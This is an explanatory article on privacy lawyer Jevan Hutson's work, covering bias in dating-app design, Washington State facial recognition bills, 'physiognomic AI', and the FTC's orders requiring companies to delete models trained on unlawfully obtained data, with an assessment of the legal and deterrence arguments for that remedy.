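# Jevan Hutson on model deletion as a remedy for unlawfully trained AI

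## Hutson's career and his earlier work on dating apps and facial recognition

Jevan Hutson is an American privacy and technology lawyer and an assistant professor at the University of Washington School of Law. In his best-known work, "America's Next 'Stop Model!'", he and Ben Winters argue that a company that trained an AI system on data it had no right to collect or use should have to destroy the system as well as the data. They call this remedy model deletion, though other writers call it algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction. They presented a draft in September 2022 at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy, and published the article in 2024.

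The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, was the first to order model deletion. In privacy cases it relies heavily on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception is simpler than unfairness. For example, a company deceives its users if it promises to delete their photographs and then keeps them. When judging unfairness, the FTC could once consider whether a practice was immoral or oppressive. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, recount how the agency moved away from that in a 1980 policy statement, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994. The test now requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no countervailing benefit outweighs. Every state has a similar statute, and some let private citizens sue.

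A trained model is the set of numbers, called weights, that a learning algorithm produces from data. Suppose someone fits a straight line to the floor areas and prices of ten thousand houses. The result is two numbers, a slope and an intercept, which can be used to price the next house just as well after the ten thousand records are deleted. A face recognition model may have millions of weights, but it works the same way. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples, and the model then runs on the weights alone. So a company ordered to delete the photographs loses little beyond the chance to train on them again, and it keeps the model it wanted them for.

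Hutson studied information science before law. The University of Washington School of Law's *Jevan Hutson*, his faculty page, lists a Cornell degree in the history of art (2016), a Cornell master's in information science (2017) and a Washington law degree (2020). DWT's *Jevan Hutson*, a profile from his former law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes his earlier work. As a student he interned at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, led AI policy work at the law school's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic, and clerked in the FTC's regional office in Seattle. He then advised companies on privacy and AI, briefly at Orrick, from 2021 to 2024 at Hintze Law, and after that at Davis Wright Tremaine, with stints in the legal departments of Microsoft and Meta. He had worked both for the agency that orders model deletion and for the kind of company that might receive such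 an order. He now directs the clinic where he was a student. His recent talks have moved from model deletion to machine unlearning, a family of techniques that remove the influence of chosen data without discarding the whole model. He also wrote about unlearning in a 2026 article.

When he and Hutson drafted their article, Winters was at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, DC. EPIC (2021) reported that he testified before the Washington State Legislature in January 2021 in support of SB 5116, a bill on automated decisions by state agencies. The bill would have required public accountability reports on automated decision systems and banned AI profiling that produces significant legal effects.

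### Dating platforms

One of Hutson's early papers, *Debiasing Desire*, reviewed the design of popular American dating and hookup platforms and examined how that design might worsen or reduce bias between users. Hutson wrote it with Jessie G. Taft, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, all of Cornell, and it appeared in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in November 2018.

The clearest case is the race filter. A user who sets one never sees the people it screens out, so even a mild preference becomes a complete exclusion, and the user never meets the person who might have changed it. Matching rules can also exclude people by race when the user hasn't asked for it. Cornell's account of the paper, *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018), gives the example of CoffeeMeetsBagel. A reporter found in 2016 that the app showed people only potential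 partners of their own race, even when they had said they had no preference.

It is harder to say how much of the bias comes from the apps. Lefkowitz reports research finding that Black users are ten times more likely to message white users than white users are to message them, but biases people already had could explain all of that difference. Men who used the platforms heavily were also more accepting of sexual racism, though either could have led to the other. Two other findings bear more directly on design. People who receive messages from users of other races become more likely to take part in interracial exchanges. And when OKCupid told badly matched pairs that they were highly compatible, they got on better than they otherwise would have. The OKCupid experiment didn't test race, but it does show that people act on what a platform suggests.

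Hutson and his co-authors proposed changes to the search and filter tools, the matching algorithm, and the platform's policies and messages to users. Some apps already did some of this. The Japanese gay app 9Monsters groups users into nine types of fictional monster, so they can sort by something other than race. Hornet bars users from mentioning race or racial preferences in their profiles.

The authors also answered the objection that a platform has no business steering anyone's love life. They argued that culture already shapes what people want and apps already influence what they choose, so a platform that leaves its design alone is still steering users. The trade journalist Harvey, in *From Academia*, quotes a fuller version of this reply from a study he does not name, probably this one, though he places it in a different journal. The researchers he quotes grant that romantic choices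 are "intensely personal" but maintain that "no design choice is neutral". They also accept limits, such as not pushing a conservative Jewish user to date outside the faith.

This reply shows that platforms cannot avoid influencing people, which is a reason to choose the influence with care, but it doesn't show that every redesign leaves users as free as before. Hutson and colleagues said that redesign need not override users' "decisional autonomy", and Hutson (2019), in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias*, said several recent changes had made apps more inclusive without limiting choice. That is true of his examples, such as wider gender options and a profile badge against HIV stigma, but less clearly true of removing a race filter. A Black user looking for other Black users loses the same tool as a white user avoiding them. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online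 Dating Platforms* (2021), a simulation study designed to test the filter and messaging proposals, acknowledges that people can find it harder to reach the partners they want without filters.

Later experimental work gave the authors some support on the question of whether choices on an app reveal settled preferences. In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos had people use a simulated dating site. Swiping and match scores led them to make racially biased choices even when they said they had not considered race, and a design change significantly reduced the bias. If that holds on real platforms, leaving the interface unchanged is a poor way to respect what users say they want.

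In 2018 Hutson and his co-authors wrote about dating apps for designers and did not ask for a law. They thought regulation unlikely because courts and legislatures are reluctant to intervene in intimate life, though Hutson did complain that a bar with ten customers a day has to follow more civil rights rules than a platform with nine million daily visitors. He did go to the legislature about facial recognition.

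### Facial recognition in Washington State

In early 2019 Washington's House of Representatives considered HB 1654, a bill to restrict government use of facial recognition. Agencies would have needed a warrant to monitor public footage with the technology, could not have run it on footage from police body cameras, and could not have used the resulting data as evidence in court (Scher, 2019). Hutson, then president of the law school's student bar association, told a public hearing that face surveillance was "a far more powerful technology with the potential to amplify existing biases". A 2018 study by researchers at MIT and Microsoft supported his concern about bias, finding that the technology was less accurate on female and dark-skinned faces. Amazon, which sold its Rekognition system to police, blamed inaccuracies on incorrect use and argued that the technology could remove human bias.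 Other opponents of the bill said the state's Department of Licensing needed facial recognition to comply with federal identification rules.

A competing bill, HB 1854, had industry backing. Stark and Hutson later compared the two bills to show how much a bill's reach can depend on its definitions. HB 1854 defined facial recognition as technology for identifying a particular person. HB 1654 also covered software that analyzes a face to judge someone's sentiment, state of mind or dangerousness, so it would have applied to vendors of emotion detection, while HB 1854 would not. HB 1654 did not become law, and a Washington State Legislature committee agenda lists it as "no action".

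Three bills followed in 2020, by which time Hutson was the clinic's lead advocate on facial recognition and AI. One of them, HB 2644, would have banned AI profiling in places of public accommodation, such as shops and restaurants, and in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, according to the Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 2644* (2020). In *Public (AI)ccomodations*, Hutson, George and colleagues (2021) argue against this kind of profiling on the grounds that no scientific consensus supports the idea that a person's face or way of moving reveals their character or future. A committee agenda lists this bill, too, as "no action".

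The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020) describes a moratorium until July 2023 on the use of facial recognition by state and local agencies and in places of public accommodation. An exemption for the Department of Licensing addressed the previous year's objection. Supporters argued that the technology would improve with time but should not do so at the expense of the people it harms most. Police representatives answered that it helps solve serious crimes and that officers treat a match as a lead, like an anonymous tip. All nine members of the committee recommended a substitute version.

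The legislature chose SB 6280 instead, which permits facial recognition under conditions. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) summarizes the version that the House passed on March 6 by 63 votes to 33. Under that version, an agency that wanted to use the technology would first file a notice of intent, then write an accountability report covering error rates and effects on civil liberties, and then hold at least three community meetings before a legislative authority voted on the report. A person would have to review any decision with legal effects, surveillance would need a warrant except in emergencies, and police could not establish probable cause from a match alone. The House version would also regulate private companies, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation.

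The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, and a Microsoft representative testified for it. Supporters said that the bill let beneficial uses continue with safeguards, and that thoughtful regulation had often improved markets for both customers and producers. Opponents included the ACLU of Washington, the state chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations and public defenders' groups. Critics said that the bill focused on process and ignored rights, that it set no consequences for an agency that failed to report, and that communities with a long history of surveillance wanted a say in whether the state used the technology, not just how. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed it. Hutson is not on the House's witness lists for SB 6280 or the moratorium, so these arguments are not his testimony, though he soon made the complaint about process in print.

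On March 12 the two chambers agreed on a compromise. Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored the moratorium, called it sensible and said it now had "adequate guardrails", according to Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. The bill became chapter 257 of the Laws of 2020 after a partial veto (Washington State Legislature, *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280*, 2020). The law took effect in July 2021 and governs state and local agencies, but omits the House's rules for private companies.

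### Physiognomic AI

Hutson makes his fullest case against laws of this type in an article with Luke Stark, a media scholar at Western University in Canada. Physiognomy is the old practice of reading character from appearance. Stark and Hutson call software "physiognomic AI" if it infers or ranks people's character, capabilities, protected class status or future prospects from their bodies or behavior. One of their examples is HireVue, whose hiring software scored candidates' faces in video interviews until January 2021, when the company dropped facial analysis but kept analyzing intonation and behavior.

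They want such systems abolished, and they reject procedural safeguards outright. Their chief example of such a safeguard is meaningful human review, which was also one of the main duties in SB 6280. They compare it to a scenario in which institutions everywhere went back to measuring skulls with calipers and reformers responded by giving each measurer a supervisor. The supervisor might catch measurement errors, but nobody would have asked whether to measure skulls at all.

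Hutson and his co-author propose using consumer protection law, which their paper itself links to model deletion. They want lawmakers to declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive in itself, as HB 2644 would have done for profiling under Washington's consumer protection act. Otherwise, they argue, the FTC and state attorneys general must challenge each product separately, and each case gives the vendor a chance to defend its science. They also don't accept the cost to business as an objection, writing that some innovation is "worth stifling" and that a firm that cannot profit without racist pseudoscience perhaps should not profit.

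The weak point of the proposed ban is its broad definition. It includes inferring "body composition" from physical characteristics, which on a plain reading covers a medical scanner that estimates body fat. Stark and Hutson accept that critics will accuse them of lumping benign technologies with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies do rest on physiognomic ideas. That may be true, but it leaves open how a legislator should treat the scanner. They also dismiss assistive uses for disabled people in a few sentences, though a ban this broad needed a longer answer.

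Stark and Hutson argue in the article that better data cannot fix a physiognomic system, because the inference itself is unjust. Under their proposal, a company would be in breach even if it had obtained every photograph with full consent. The later work on model deletion starts from the opposite case, in which the company had no right to the training data but what the model does may be perfectly acceptable.

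## What the FTC's model deletion orders require, from 2019 to today

The FTC's model deletion orders usually cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with data it unlawfully obtained or used. If ten of the ten thousand house records in the earlier example were unlawfully obtained, such an order would require deleting both the slope and the intercept, even if leaving out those ten records would hardly change either number. In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and considers it potentially disproportionate. No statute or regulation deals specifically with the remedy, and the FTC has changed the wording of its orders from case to case.

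### The first three orders

Cambridge Analytica sold voter profiling to American political campaigns. Commissioner Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that the firm became interested in research that predicted personalities from the Facebook pages people had "liked". In 2014 its British affiliate, SCL Elections, made a deal with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Kogan's app paid Americans a few dollars to answer a survey and hand over their Facebook data. Half refused at first. The app then promised not to download "your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which connect people to their profiles.

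At the time, Facebook also let some apps collect data about a user's friends. About 250,000 to 270,000 people authorized the app, which gave Kogan and the firm data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used these users' survey answers and likes to train an algorithm that could predict personality from likes alone. He then used it to score the friends, who had not taken the survey, and the firm helped match the scores to voter records.

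The FTC charged the company with deception under Section 5 over the app's promise and false claims that the company still took part in Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe. The company never answered the complaint, so the Commission took the alleged facts as true. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, required the company to destroy the Facebook data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from it in whole or in part. The company had to do this within ten days of the order's effective date, or of the data's return if a government agency was holding it. Within thirty days, it had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data.

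By then Cambridge Analytica had been in Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the kind that liquidates a company, for eighteen months. It had no business left, so the order had almost no effect on it. The order may still have affected others, because it bound the company's successors and barred them from selling or benefiting from the data and anything derived from it. That would have made it hard to sell the models as an asset.

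The case also gives a reason to be wary of sworn statements that data has been deleted. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had done so, but according to Phillips, other people or companies still had the data or models based on it.

Everalbum, the second company to receive such an order, was still in business. It ran Ever, a free photo storage app, and sold face recognition technology under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. Instead, it turned the feature on automatically, with no way to turn it off, for all users outside the European Union and three US states. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra identified the states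 as Illinois, Texas and Washington, which had all passed laws on facial recognition or biometric data. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

The Everalbum case was also a deception case under Section 5, but the company settled. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* uses the term "affected work product", which became common in later orders. It means "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum had thirty days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It had ninety days to delete the affected work product and any face embeddings, the strings of numbers that represent a face, unless the user had expressly consented to them. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. It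 could keep material that a court, an agency or another legal obligation required it to preserve, but it had to list what it kept and why.

The definition of affected work product has no exception for consent, and it covers photos from all of Ever's users, including those in places where the company had not automatically turned on face recognition. So the order covered more than the deception the FTC had alleged.

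Everalbum paid no fine. The law firm Perkins Coie explained that the FTC could not obtain civil penalties for the Section 5 violations themselves, though breaking the settlement could cost more than $43,000 per violation. Chopra regretted the lack of a penalty but welcomed the deletion of the models, calling it "an important course correction".

It is not clear how much Everalbum lost. Paravision said its most recent model used no data from the Ever app, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The company also said it had already deleted the training data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. If both statements are true, Everalbum gave up a model it had already replaced.

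The third order concerned Kurbo, a weight loss app that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed to children as young as eight. The app recorded what they ate, how active they were and what they weighed. The legal basis this time was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data online from children under 13. The FTC (2022) alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were over 13. Hundreds did so and later changed their birthdates to show they were younger, yet they kept their access until FTC staff contacted WW. Parents who signed up their children on the website saw a notice about data collection only if they clicked one link among many.

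WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, and a federal court approved the settlement in March 2022. They had to destroy the children's data unless parents later agreed to let them keep it. They also had ninety days to destroy any affected work product and swear that they had done so. The FTC did not identify any particular algorithm when it announced the settlement, so the companies may have had little work product to destroy. None of the first three cases is good evidence of how model deletion affects a company that depends on the model.

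### Settlements that left the models alone

On July 24, 2019, four months before its order against Cambridge Analytica, the FTC accepted settlements with Kogan and with Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive. Both had to destroy the data from the app and any algorithms derived from it. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with Facebook for violating an earlier privacy order. Facebook paid $5 billion but kept its face recognition technology, even though its use of face recognition was part of the case.

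The FTC treated Google in much the same way that September. It accused Google of collecting data from viewers of children's YouTube channels without parental consent, and settled by a vote of three to two. The settlement included $170 million in monetary relief, according to *Separate Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (Phillips, 2019). Google did not have to delete or retrain its recommendation system.

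Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the settlement let Google profit from breaking the law. A recommendation system holds people's attention better the more it learns about what they watch. Google's system had learned from children's viewing habits, while rivals that followed COPPA had to do without that data. Chopra's estimate of Google's gains included advertising revenue but not the added value of "its predictive algorithm trained by ill-gotten data", which he said the settlement would not reverse. Simons and Wilson, two of the commissioners who voted for the settlement, replied that the penalty exceeded the company's gains.

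Chopra's figures are redacted in the published dissent, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the disagreement about money. His point about the algorithm doesn't depend on them. A company that pays a fine once can keep using the model and training it further, so the fine would also have to cover the model's future value. Neither side published an estimate of that value.

Chopra also complained that the FTC was harder on small companies than on large ones. That was a fair description of 2019, when Kogan and a bankrupt firm had to destroy their algorithms while Facebook and Google kept theirs. It has fit less well since 2023, when the FTC obtained model deletion orders against Amazon's subsidiary Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

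Amazon did not have to destroy any models in the FTC's 2023 case over its Alexa voice assistant, though commentators sometimes count the case as model deletion. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used children's voice recordings to train Alexa to understand children and had misled parents about deleting them. Amazon paid a $25 million penalty. According to the FTC, the order prohibits Amazon from using voice or location data "for the creation or improvement of any data product" once a customer has asked it to delete that data. Wilf-Townsend points out that this restricts only future training, so Amazon could keep whatever its models had already learned from the recordings.

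### Later orders

The FTC used the remedy more often from 2023. The table summarizes seven orders, drawing on Wilf-Townsend and on Locke Lord, a law firm.

| Company and date of order | Subject of the case | What the company must destroy, besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, June 2023 | Staff access to customers' home videos, and poor security | Models and algorithms developed from reviewing and annotating the videos, unless deletion is technically infeasible |
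| Edmodo, June 2023 | Collection of children's data without parental consent | Models and algorithms developed in whole or in part with the data |
| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | Models, algorithms and other data derived in whole or in part from customers' photos and videos |
| X-Mode, April 2024 | Improper collection of location data | "Data products": models, algorithms and derived data |
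| Avast, June 2024 | Sale of browsing data after a promise to block online tracking | Models, algorithms and software based on the data |
| Gravy Analytics, January 2025 | Location data | Similar wording to X-Mode |
| Mobilewalla, January 2025 | Location data | Similar wording to X-Mode |

Ring's order has the most lenient wording of these. Ring sells home security cameras, and the FTC described the models at issue as derived from videos that the company had unlawfully reviewed. The order makes an exception for technical infeasibility, which the Everalbum order does not. This exception is hard to interpret, because a company can nearly always delete a file. It might apply if Ring could not work out which of its models had used the annotated videos. On that reading, a company with poor records would have an advantage over one that had kept careful track of its data.

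The orders against X-Mode and the other location data companies cover derived data as well as models. Derived data could include a list of people whom a company had classified by the places they visited. Such a list can be as revealing as the raw location records, and a company that had to delete only its models could keep selling it.

Most of the earlier cases concerned how the company had obtained data or what it had promised about it, but in Rite Aid's case the FTC objected to how the company used face recognition on its customers. The FTC brought the case under the unfairness part of Section 5, and Locke Lord describes unfairness as harder to prove than deception. The order also required Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received the data to delete any models they had trained on it.

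In a Jotwell review, Margot Kaminski discusses the legal scholar Christina Lee's argument that the FTC has been using model deletion as two distinct remedies. One takes away the benefit of unlawfully obtained data. The other works like a product recall, removing a model because its use is harming people, and it could apply even if the company had obtained all its data properly.

Lee's distinction helps explain Hutson's work. Stark and Hutson objected to physiognomic AI because of what it infers about people, regardless of where the data came from, which would support a recall. The argument about unlawful training data supports only the first remedy. The Rite Aid case partly fits both arguments, since Kaminski says the FTC pursued the company over unlawfully gathered data as well as unfair use.

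The FTC had used model deletion against ten companies by January 2025. In a 2026 interview on the UW School of Law's podcast, Hutson said that the FTC had used the remedy "upwards of nine times" since 2019. The count would be higher if it included the settlements with Kogan and Nix, or if the restriction on future training in the Alexa case counted as model deletion.

The FTC's first two model deletion cases began under Joseph Simons, who chaired the Commission during President Trump's first term, when it issued the Cambridge Analytica order and proposed the Everalbum settlement. Most of the orders date from the time of Lina Khan, who was chair when the FTC announced the Kurbo settlement, and Hutson credited the remedy to the agency under her. Kaminski suggests one reason the orders increased is that in 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the FTC's main ways of recovering money from companies,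 which model deletion may have partly replaced.

In 2022 the FTC considered including model deletion in a general regulation on commercial surveillance, but Wilf-Townsend found no such regulation in force when he wrote in 2025. Lawyers had begun to plan for deletion orders anyway. Locke Lord advises companies to keep several versions of their databases, some without the higher-risk data, to limit what they might lose under an order. This would help most if the company also trained separate models on the safer versions.

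### Requests in court and the position since January 2025

No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case, and the companies in later cases settled. Judges approved some of the settlements, including Kurbo's, but heard no challenge to the remedy, so the FTC's authority to order it remained untested.

States and private companies have also asked courts to order model deletion. Texas requested it in a suit accusing Meta of violating the state's biometric privacy law. The New York Times, which accuses OpenAI of infringing copyright by training on its articles, asked the court to have OpenAI's language models destroyed, along with any training sets that contain the newspaper's work. In a February 2024 count cited by Wilf-Townsend, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson found similar requests in four of sixteen copyright complaints over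 generative AI.

The Times has a more specific legal basis for seeking a model's destruction than the FTC does. The Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies, whereas the FTC relies on its general power to order relief. But the Times would have to persuade a court that a language model is such an article, and destruction is discretionary under the Act, so a judge could find infringement and leave the model in place. If a court did order destruction, OpenAI could lose its main products, a far larger loss than companies faced in the FTC's early cases.

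The two latest FTC orders that Wilf-Townsend lists, against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, date from January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration. The FTC was not using the remedy consistently even then. Its settlement four days later with the video game maker Cognosphere, which it accused of unlawful data collection among other things, apparently did not require model deletion.

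His list ends there, so it does not show whether the FTC has kept using the remedy under new leadership. In his 2026 interview, Hutson said that regulators needed to police the limits of privacy law and mostly had not, and the one exception he gave was the FTC under Khan. This suggests that he had not seen much sign of the remedy since then, but he was answering a general question and did not go through the agency's later cases.

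## The case Hutson and Winters make for model deletion

Hutson and Winters argue that the FTC should order model deletion more often and lawmakers should write the remedy into statute so that companies have less room to challenge it. The FTC had issued only three such orders when they circulated their draft, which they revised before the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* published it.

Hutson and Winters drew on two earlier arguments. In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), the law professor Tiffany Li used the term "algorithmic shadow" for the imprint that training data leave on a model. Because deleting the data does not remove this shadow, she argued that privacy law should also cover the model. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and two colleagues wrote, in an article quoted by Wilf-Townsend, that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the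 data or any algorithm" developed with it.

The conference draft of *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) had the subtitle "Algorithmic Disgorgement", which was Slaughter's term. Disgorgement is the court-ordered surrender of gains from wrongdoing. A court can give the money it takes from a fraudster to the people he cheated, but nobody receives anything when a company deletes a model. Hutson and Winters acknowledged this mismatch in the draft, and they changed the subtitle to "Model Deletion" for publication.

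They also had doubts about the word "algorithmic". DataEthics.eu raises a similar point about the FTC's orders, which list algorithms among the things a company must destroy. Strictly speaking, an algorithm is a set of instructions, such as the procedure for fitting a line to house prices. Any statistics textbook contains that procedure, so deleting a company's copy would achieve nothing. The data gave the company the line's slope and intercept, not the procedure.

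The choice of name can also matter in court, because disgorgement has its own rules. The draft suggests that the Securities and Exchange Commission might use the remedy too, but notes that in 2020 the Supreme Court limited the agency's disgorgement awards to net profits and required them to benefit victims. Congress strengthened the agency's powers soon afterwards. Even so, a deletion order would fit badly under a rule written for money that victims can receive.

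### What a model keeps

Hutson and Winters start from the fact that a model still works after its training data are gone. In his 2026 interview with the University of Washington School of Law, Hutson said that a large language model's training data are "baked into billions of parameters" (weights).

Wilf-Townsend describes two kinds of harm that can continue. A model may reveal its training data. Google researchers, for example, extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT, word for word. A model may also be used to infer things about people who were never in the data. One trained on unlawfully obtained health records, for instance, could be used to predict illness in strangers. The company can also keep selling the model or use it to help train the next one.

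But some models, like the house-price model with ten unlawful records, keep very little of the disputed data, and the company gains almost nothing from it. Hutson and Winters do not ask the enforcer to show that the data made a difference. They acknowledge in the draft that it takes little to contaminate a model. A privacy policy that failed to mention training might be enough, and some companies would not survive losing the model. They present this as a sign of the remedy's importance, because it gives companies a strong reason to be careful. So when the data contributed little, the case for deletion rests almost entirely on deterrence.

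### Deterrence

A company can treat a fine as a business expense if its model earns more than the fine. Hutson and Winters say in the published article that model deletion would "disincentivize wanton data extractionism". Slaughter wanted companies considering training on illegally collected data to conclude that it was "not worth it".

Wilf-Townsend grants that a large enough fine might deter companies as effectively as deletion, but sees no reason to expect existing damages rules to produce fines that large. Deletion avoids having to calculate the company's gain, which the commissioners disagreed about in the 2019 YouTube case.

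Critics have compared model deletion to a blunt hammer. Hutson and Winters partly accept the comparison, but they say the bluntness is deliberate, because the aim is to remove the incentive to collect data carelessly and in bulk.

A simple calculation supports their case. Suppose a company's model would be worth $100 million if it trained only on lawful data, unlawful data would add $5 million, and the chance of getting caught is one in ten. If the penalty takes away only the extra $5 million, a company that breaks the law ends up with $104.5 million on average, which is more than the $100 million it would have by obeying the law. If the penalty is the loss of the whole model, the average falls to $94.5 million, which is less. When enforcers catch few violations, a penalty limited to the gain is too weak. Deletion is stronger because it also takes the value the company built lawfully.

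By the same reasoning, deletion is a weak deterrent for a company whose model depends entirely on unlawful data, because the company has no lawful value to lose. If the FTC catches it, the company is back where it started, minus its costs, and otherwise it keeps everything. The draft names Clearview AI, which built its face recognition system on photographs scraped from social networks, as a possible target. Deletion would stop such a company from using the model, but deterring others would probably also require a fine, like the one in the Kurbo settlement.

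There is little evidence yet of how companies respond to model deletion. In 2024, Hutson discussed the remedy with the FTC's Benjamin Wiseman on a SXSW panel, *Ripping Out the Machine*, whose description left open whether deletion could change companies' behavior. Locke Lord's advice to keep separate versions of a database suggests that some companies may limit their possible losses without collecting less data.

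### Data provenance and the enforcers

Hutson and Winters also expect the threat of deletion to improve data provenance, meaning records of where each piece of training data came from and which models used it. Suppose a company with forty models learns that one supplier obtained its photographs unlawfully. If only three models used the photographs, the company may be unable to clear the other thirty-seven without good records.

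Some companies cannot produce such records. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2023) pointed out that developers sometimes don't know which part of a dataset was collected illegally, because data pass from site to site and people scrape them without permission. Hutson and Winters concede that tracing data through years of old models is difficult, but they argue that neither bad records nor the size of a company's systems should excuse it from deleting models.

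The threat of deletion encourages good records if a company must prove that its model was not trained on unlawful data, but if the FTC must prove that it was, missing records protect the company. The FTC's early orders left companies to identify the affected models themselves, so a company with poor records could overlook a model in good faith, and the agency would struggle to prove otherwise. This is a good reason for Hutson and Winters's further proposal that the law require provenance records before anything goes wrong. Such a duty would probably be hard to meet for the largest models. In the 2026 interview, Hutson said that the way they absorb data makes "even data mapping incredibly hard".

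Finally, agencies know less than the companies they police, and Hutson and Winters write in the published article that model deletion "levels the playing field for law enforcement". This is convincing when an agency can't work out how much a company gained, because it can order deletion without knowing. The argument is less convincing when the agency doesn't know which models used the data. It needs that information, which the company usually has, to write a precise order and check that the company has obeyed it.

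In the draft, Hutson and Winters also predict faster cases with less political interference. A remedy alone cannot achieve that, because the FTC must still show that a company broke the law, and a majority of commissioners must agree to act. They credit the Kurbo settlement largely to COPPA, whose specific duties made the violations easy to show. This supports clearer laws, which they also ask for, more than it supports deletion.

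### Legal authority after *AMG Capital*

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The FTC had also used this section to recover money from companies, until the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that it could not. Under this holding, Roberts and Levintow (2021) write in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. FTC*, authority to seek an injunction "means just that, and nothing more".

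Hutson and Winters were inconsistent about this case in the conference draft. They concluded in one passage that the FTC can no longer seek deletion under Section 13(b), but stressed in another that the Court restricted monetary relief and that deletion is not monetary.

The second view is the stronger one. The Court ruled out orders to pay money for past conduct but said that Section 13(b) authorizes forward-looking orders that don't involve money. An order to delete a model transfers no money and prevents future use. Wilf-Townsend concludes that the decision should not affect model deletion and cites the published version of Hutson and Winters's article in support, so they seem to have dropped the concession. According to Kelley Drye's *Post-AMG Scorecard (Updated)*, a court held in July 2021 that *AMG* did not prevent the FTC from seeking permanent injunctions in its case against a company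 called American Future, though that case did not concern a model.

A company could still argue that deletion is disgorgement under another name. Slaughter justified it by saying that wrongdoers should not keep what they gained, which concerns the original violation. The FTC would have a stronger case if it showed that the model would go on causing harm, for example by revealing people's data. Hutson and Winters's change of title is therefore useful in court as well as more accurate. For the same reason, deterrence, on which much of their policy argument relies, may be of limited help to the FTC under Section 13(b).

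The draft describes two other routes to a deletion order. One is a settlement, as with Everalbum and Kurbo. A company may agree to terms that a court would not have imposed, so those orders are weak evidence of what the FTC could obtain from a company that contested the case. The other route is available only against a company already under a final FTC order. If the company violates that order, a court can impose civil penalties and any further equitable relief it considers appropriate, which could include deletion.

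That list leaves out the route the FTC took first. The agency used its own administrative proceedings to order Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms, with no settlement and no earlier order to enforce. A company can appeal such an order to a federal court of appeals.

Slaughter based the FTC's authority on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". Under Section 13(b), a court would also weigh the interests of the parties and the public. A judge could therefore accept that the FTC may seek deletion but still refuse to order it in a particular case.

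### Proposals for legislation

A statute that explicitly provided for model deletion would settle most of these doubts. Hutson and Winters say lawmakers could create it as a remedy, which a court or agency would impose after finding a violation, or as an individual right, which Li favors. They describe this part of their work as an extension of hers. An individual right would be harder to design because a model may have been trained on data from millions of people, and the statute would have to specify whether one of them could have it destroyed for everyone else. Hutson and Winters do not address that question in the draft.

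Hutson and Winters would extend model deletion beyond the FTC. They argue that state attorneys general could already seek it under state consumer protection laws, though none had obtained it by the time of the draft. They also suggest adding it to anti-discrimination and intellectual property law. A discrimination case might not involve how a company obtained its data, so the remedy would need a different justification there from the one they give for unlawfully obtained data.

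Their other proposals are meant to make violations easier to prove. American adults have no general equivalent of COPPA's rules on notice and consent, so the FTC usually has to show that a company acted unfairly or deceptively. Hutson and Winters want a duty of data minimization, which would let companies collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as they need it. A weather app that stored a year of its users' movements would probably violate such a rule even if its privacy policy disclosed the practice. The rule should also make deletion necessary less often, because companies would hold less data to train on.

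The draft also calls for provenance rules, audits, impact assessments and a right for individuals to sue. Some of this would not need new legislation. The FTC could adopt rules under its existing powers, and Hutson and Winters suggested that California and Colorado include provenance requirements in their privacy regulations.

Wilf-Townsend found that no legislature had adopted the central proposal by 2025. Congress had not passed a general privacy law, and the 2022 federal bill that Hutson and Winters cited for its data minimization rules did not become law.

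### Which models, and who checks

The FTC's first three orders did not name specific models. Hutson and Winters want agencies to list at least the models and products they already know about. A list would settle the easy cases and leave a company less room to interpret the order narrowly.

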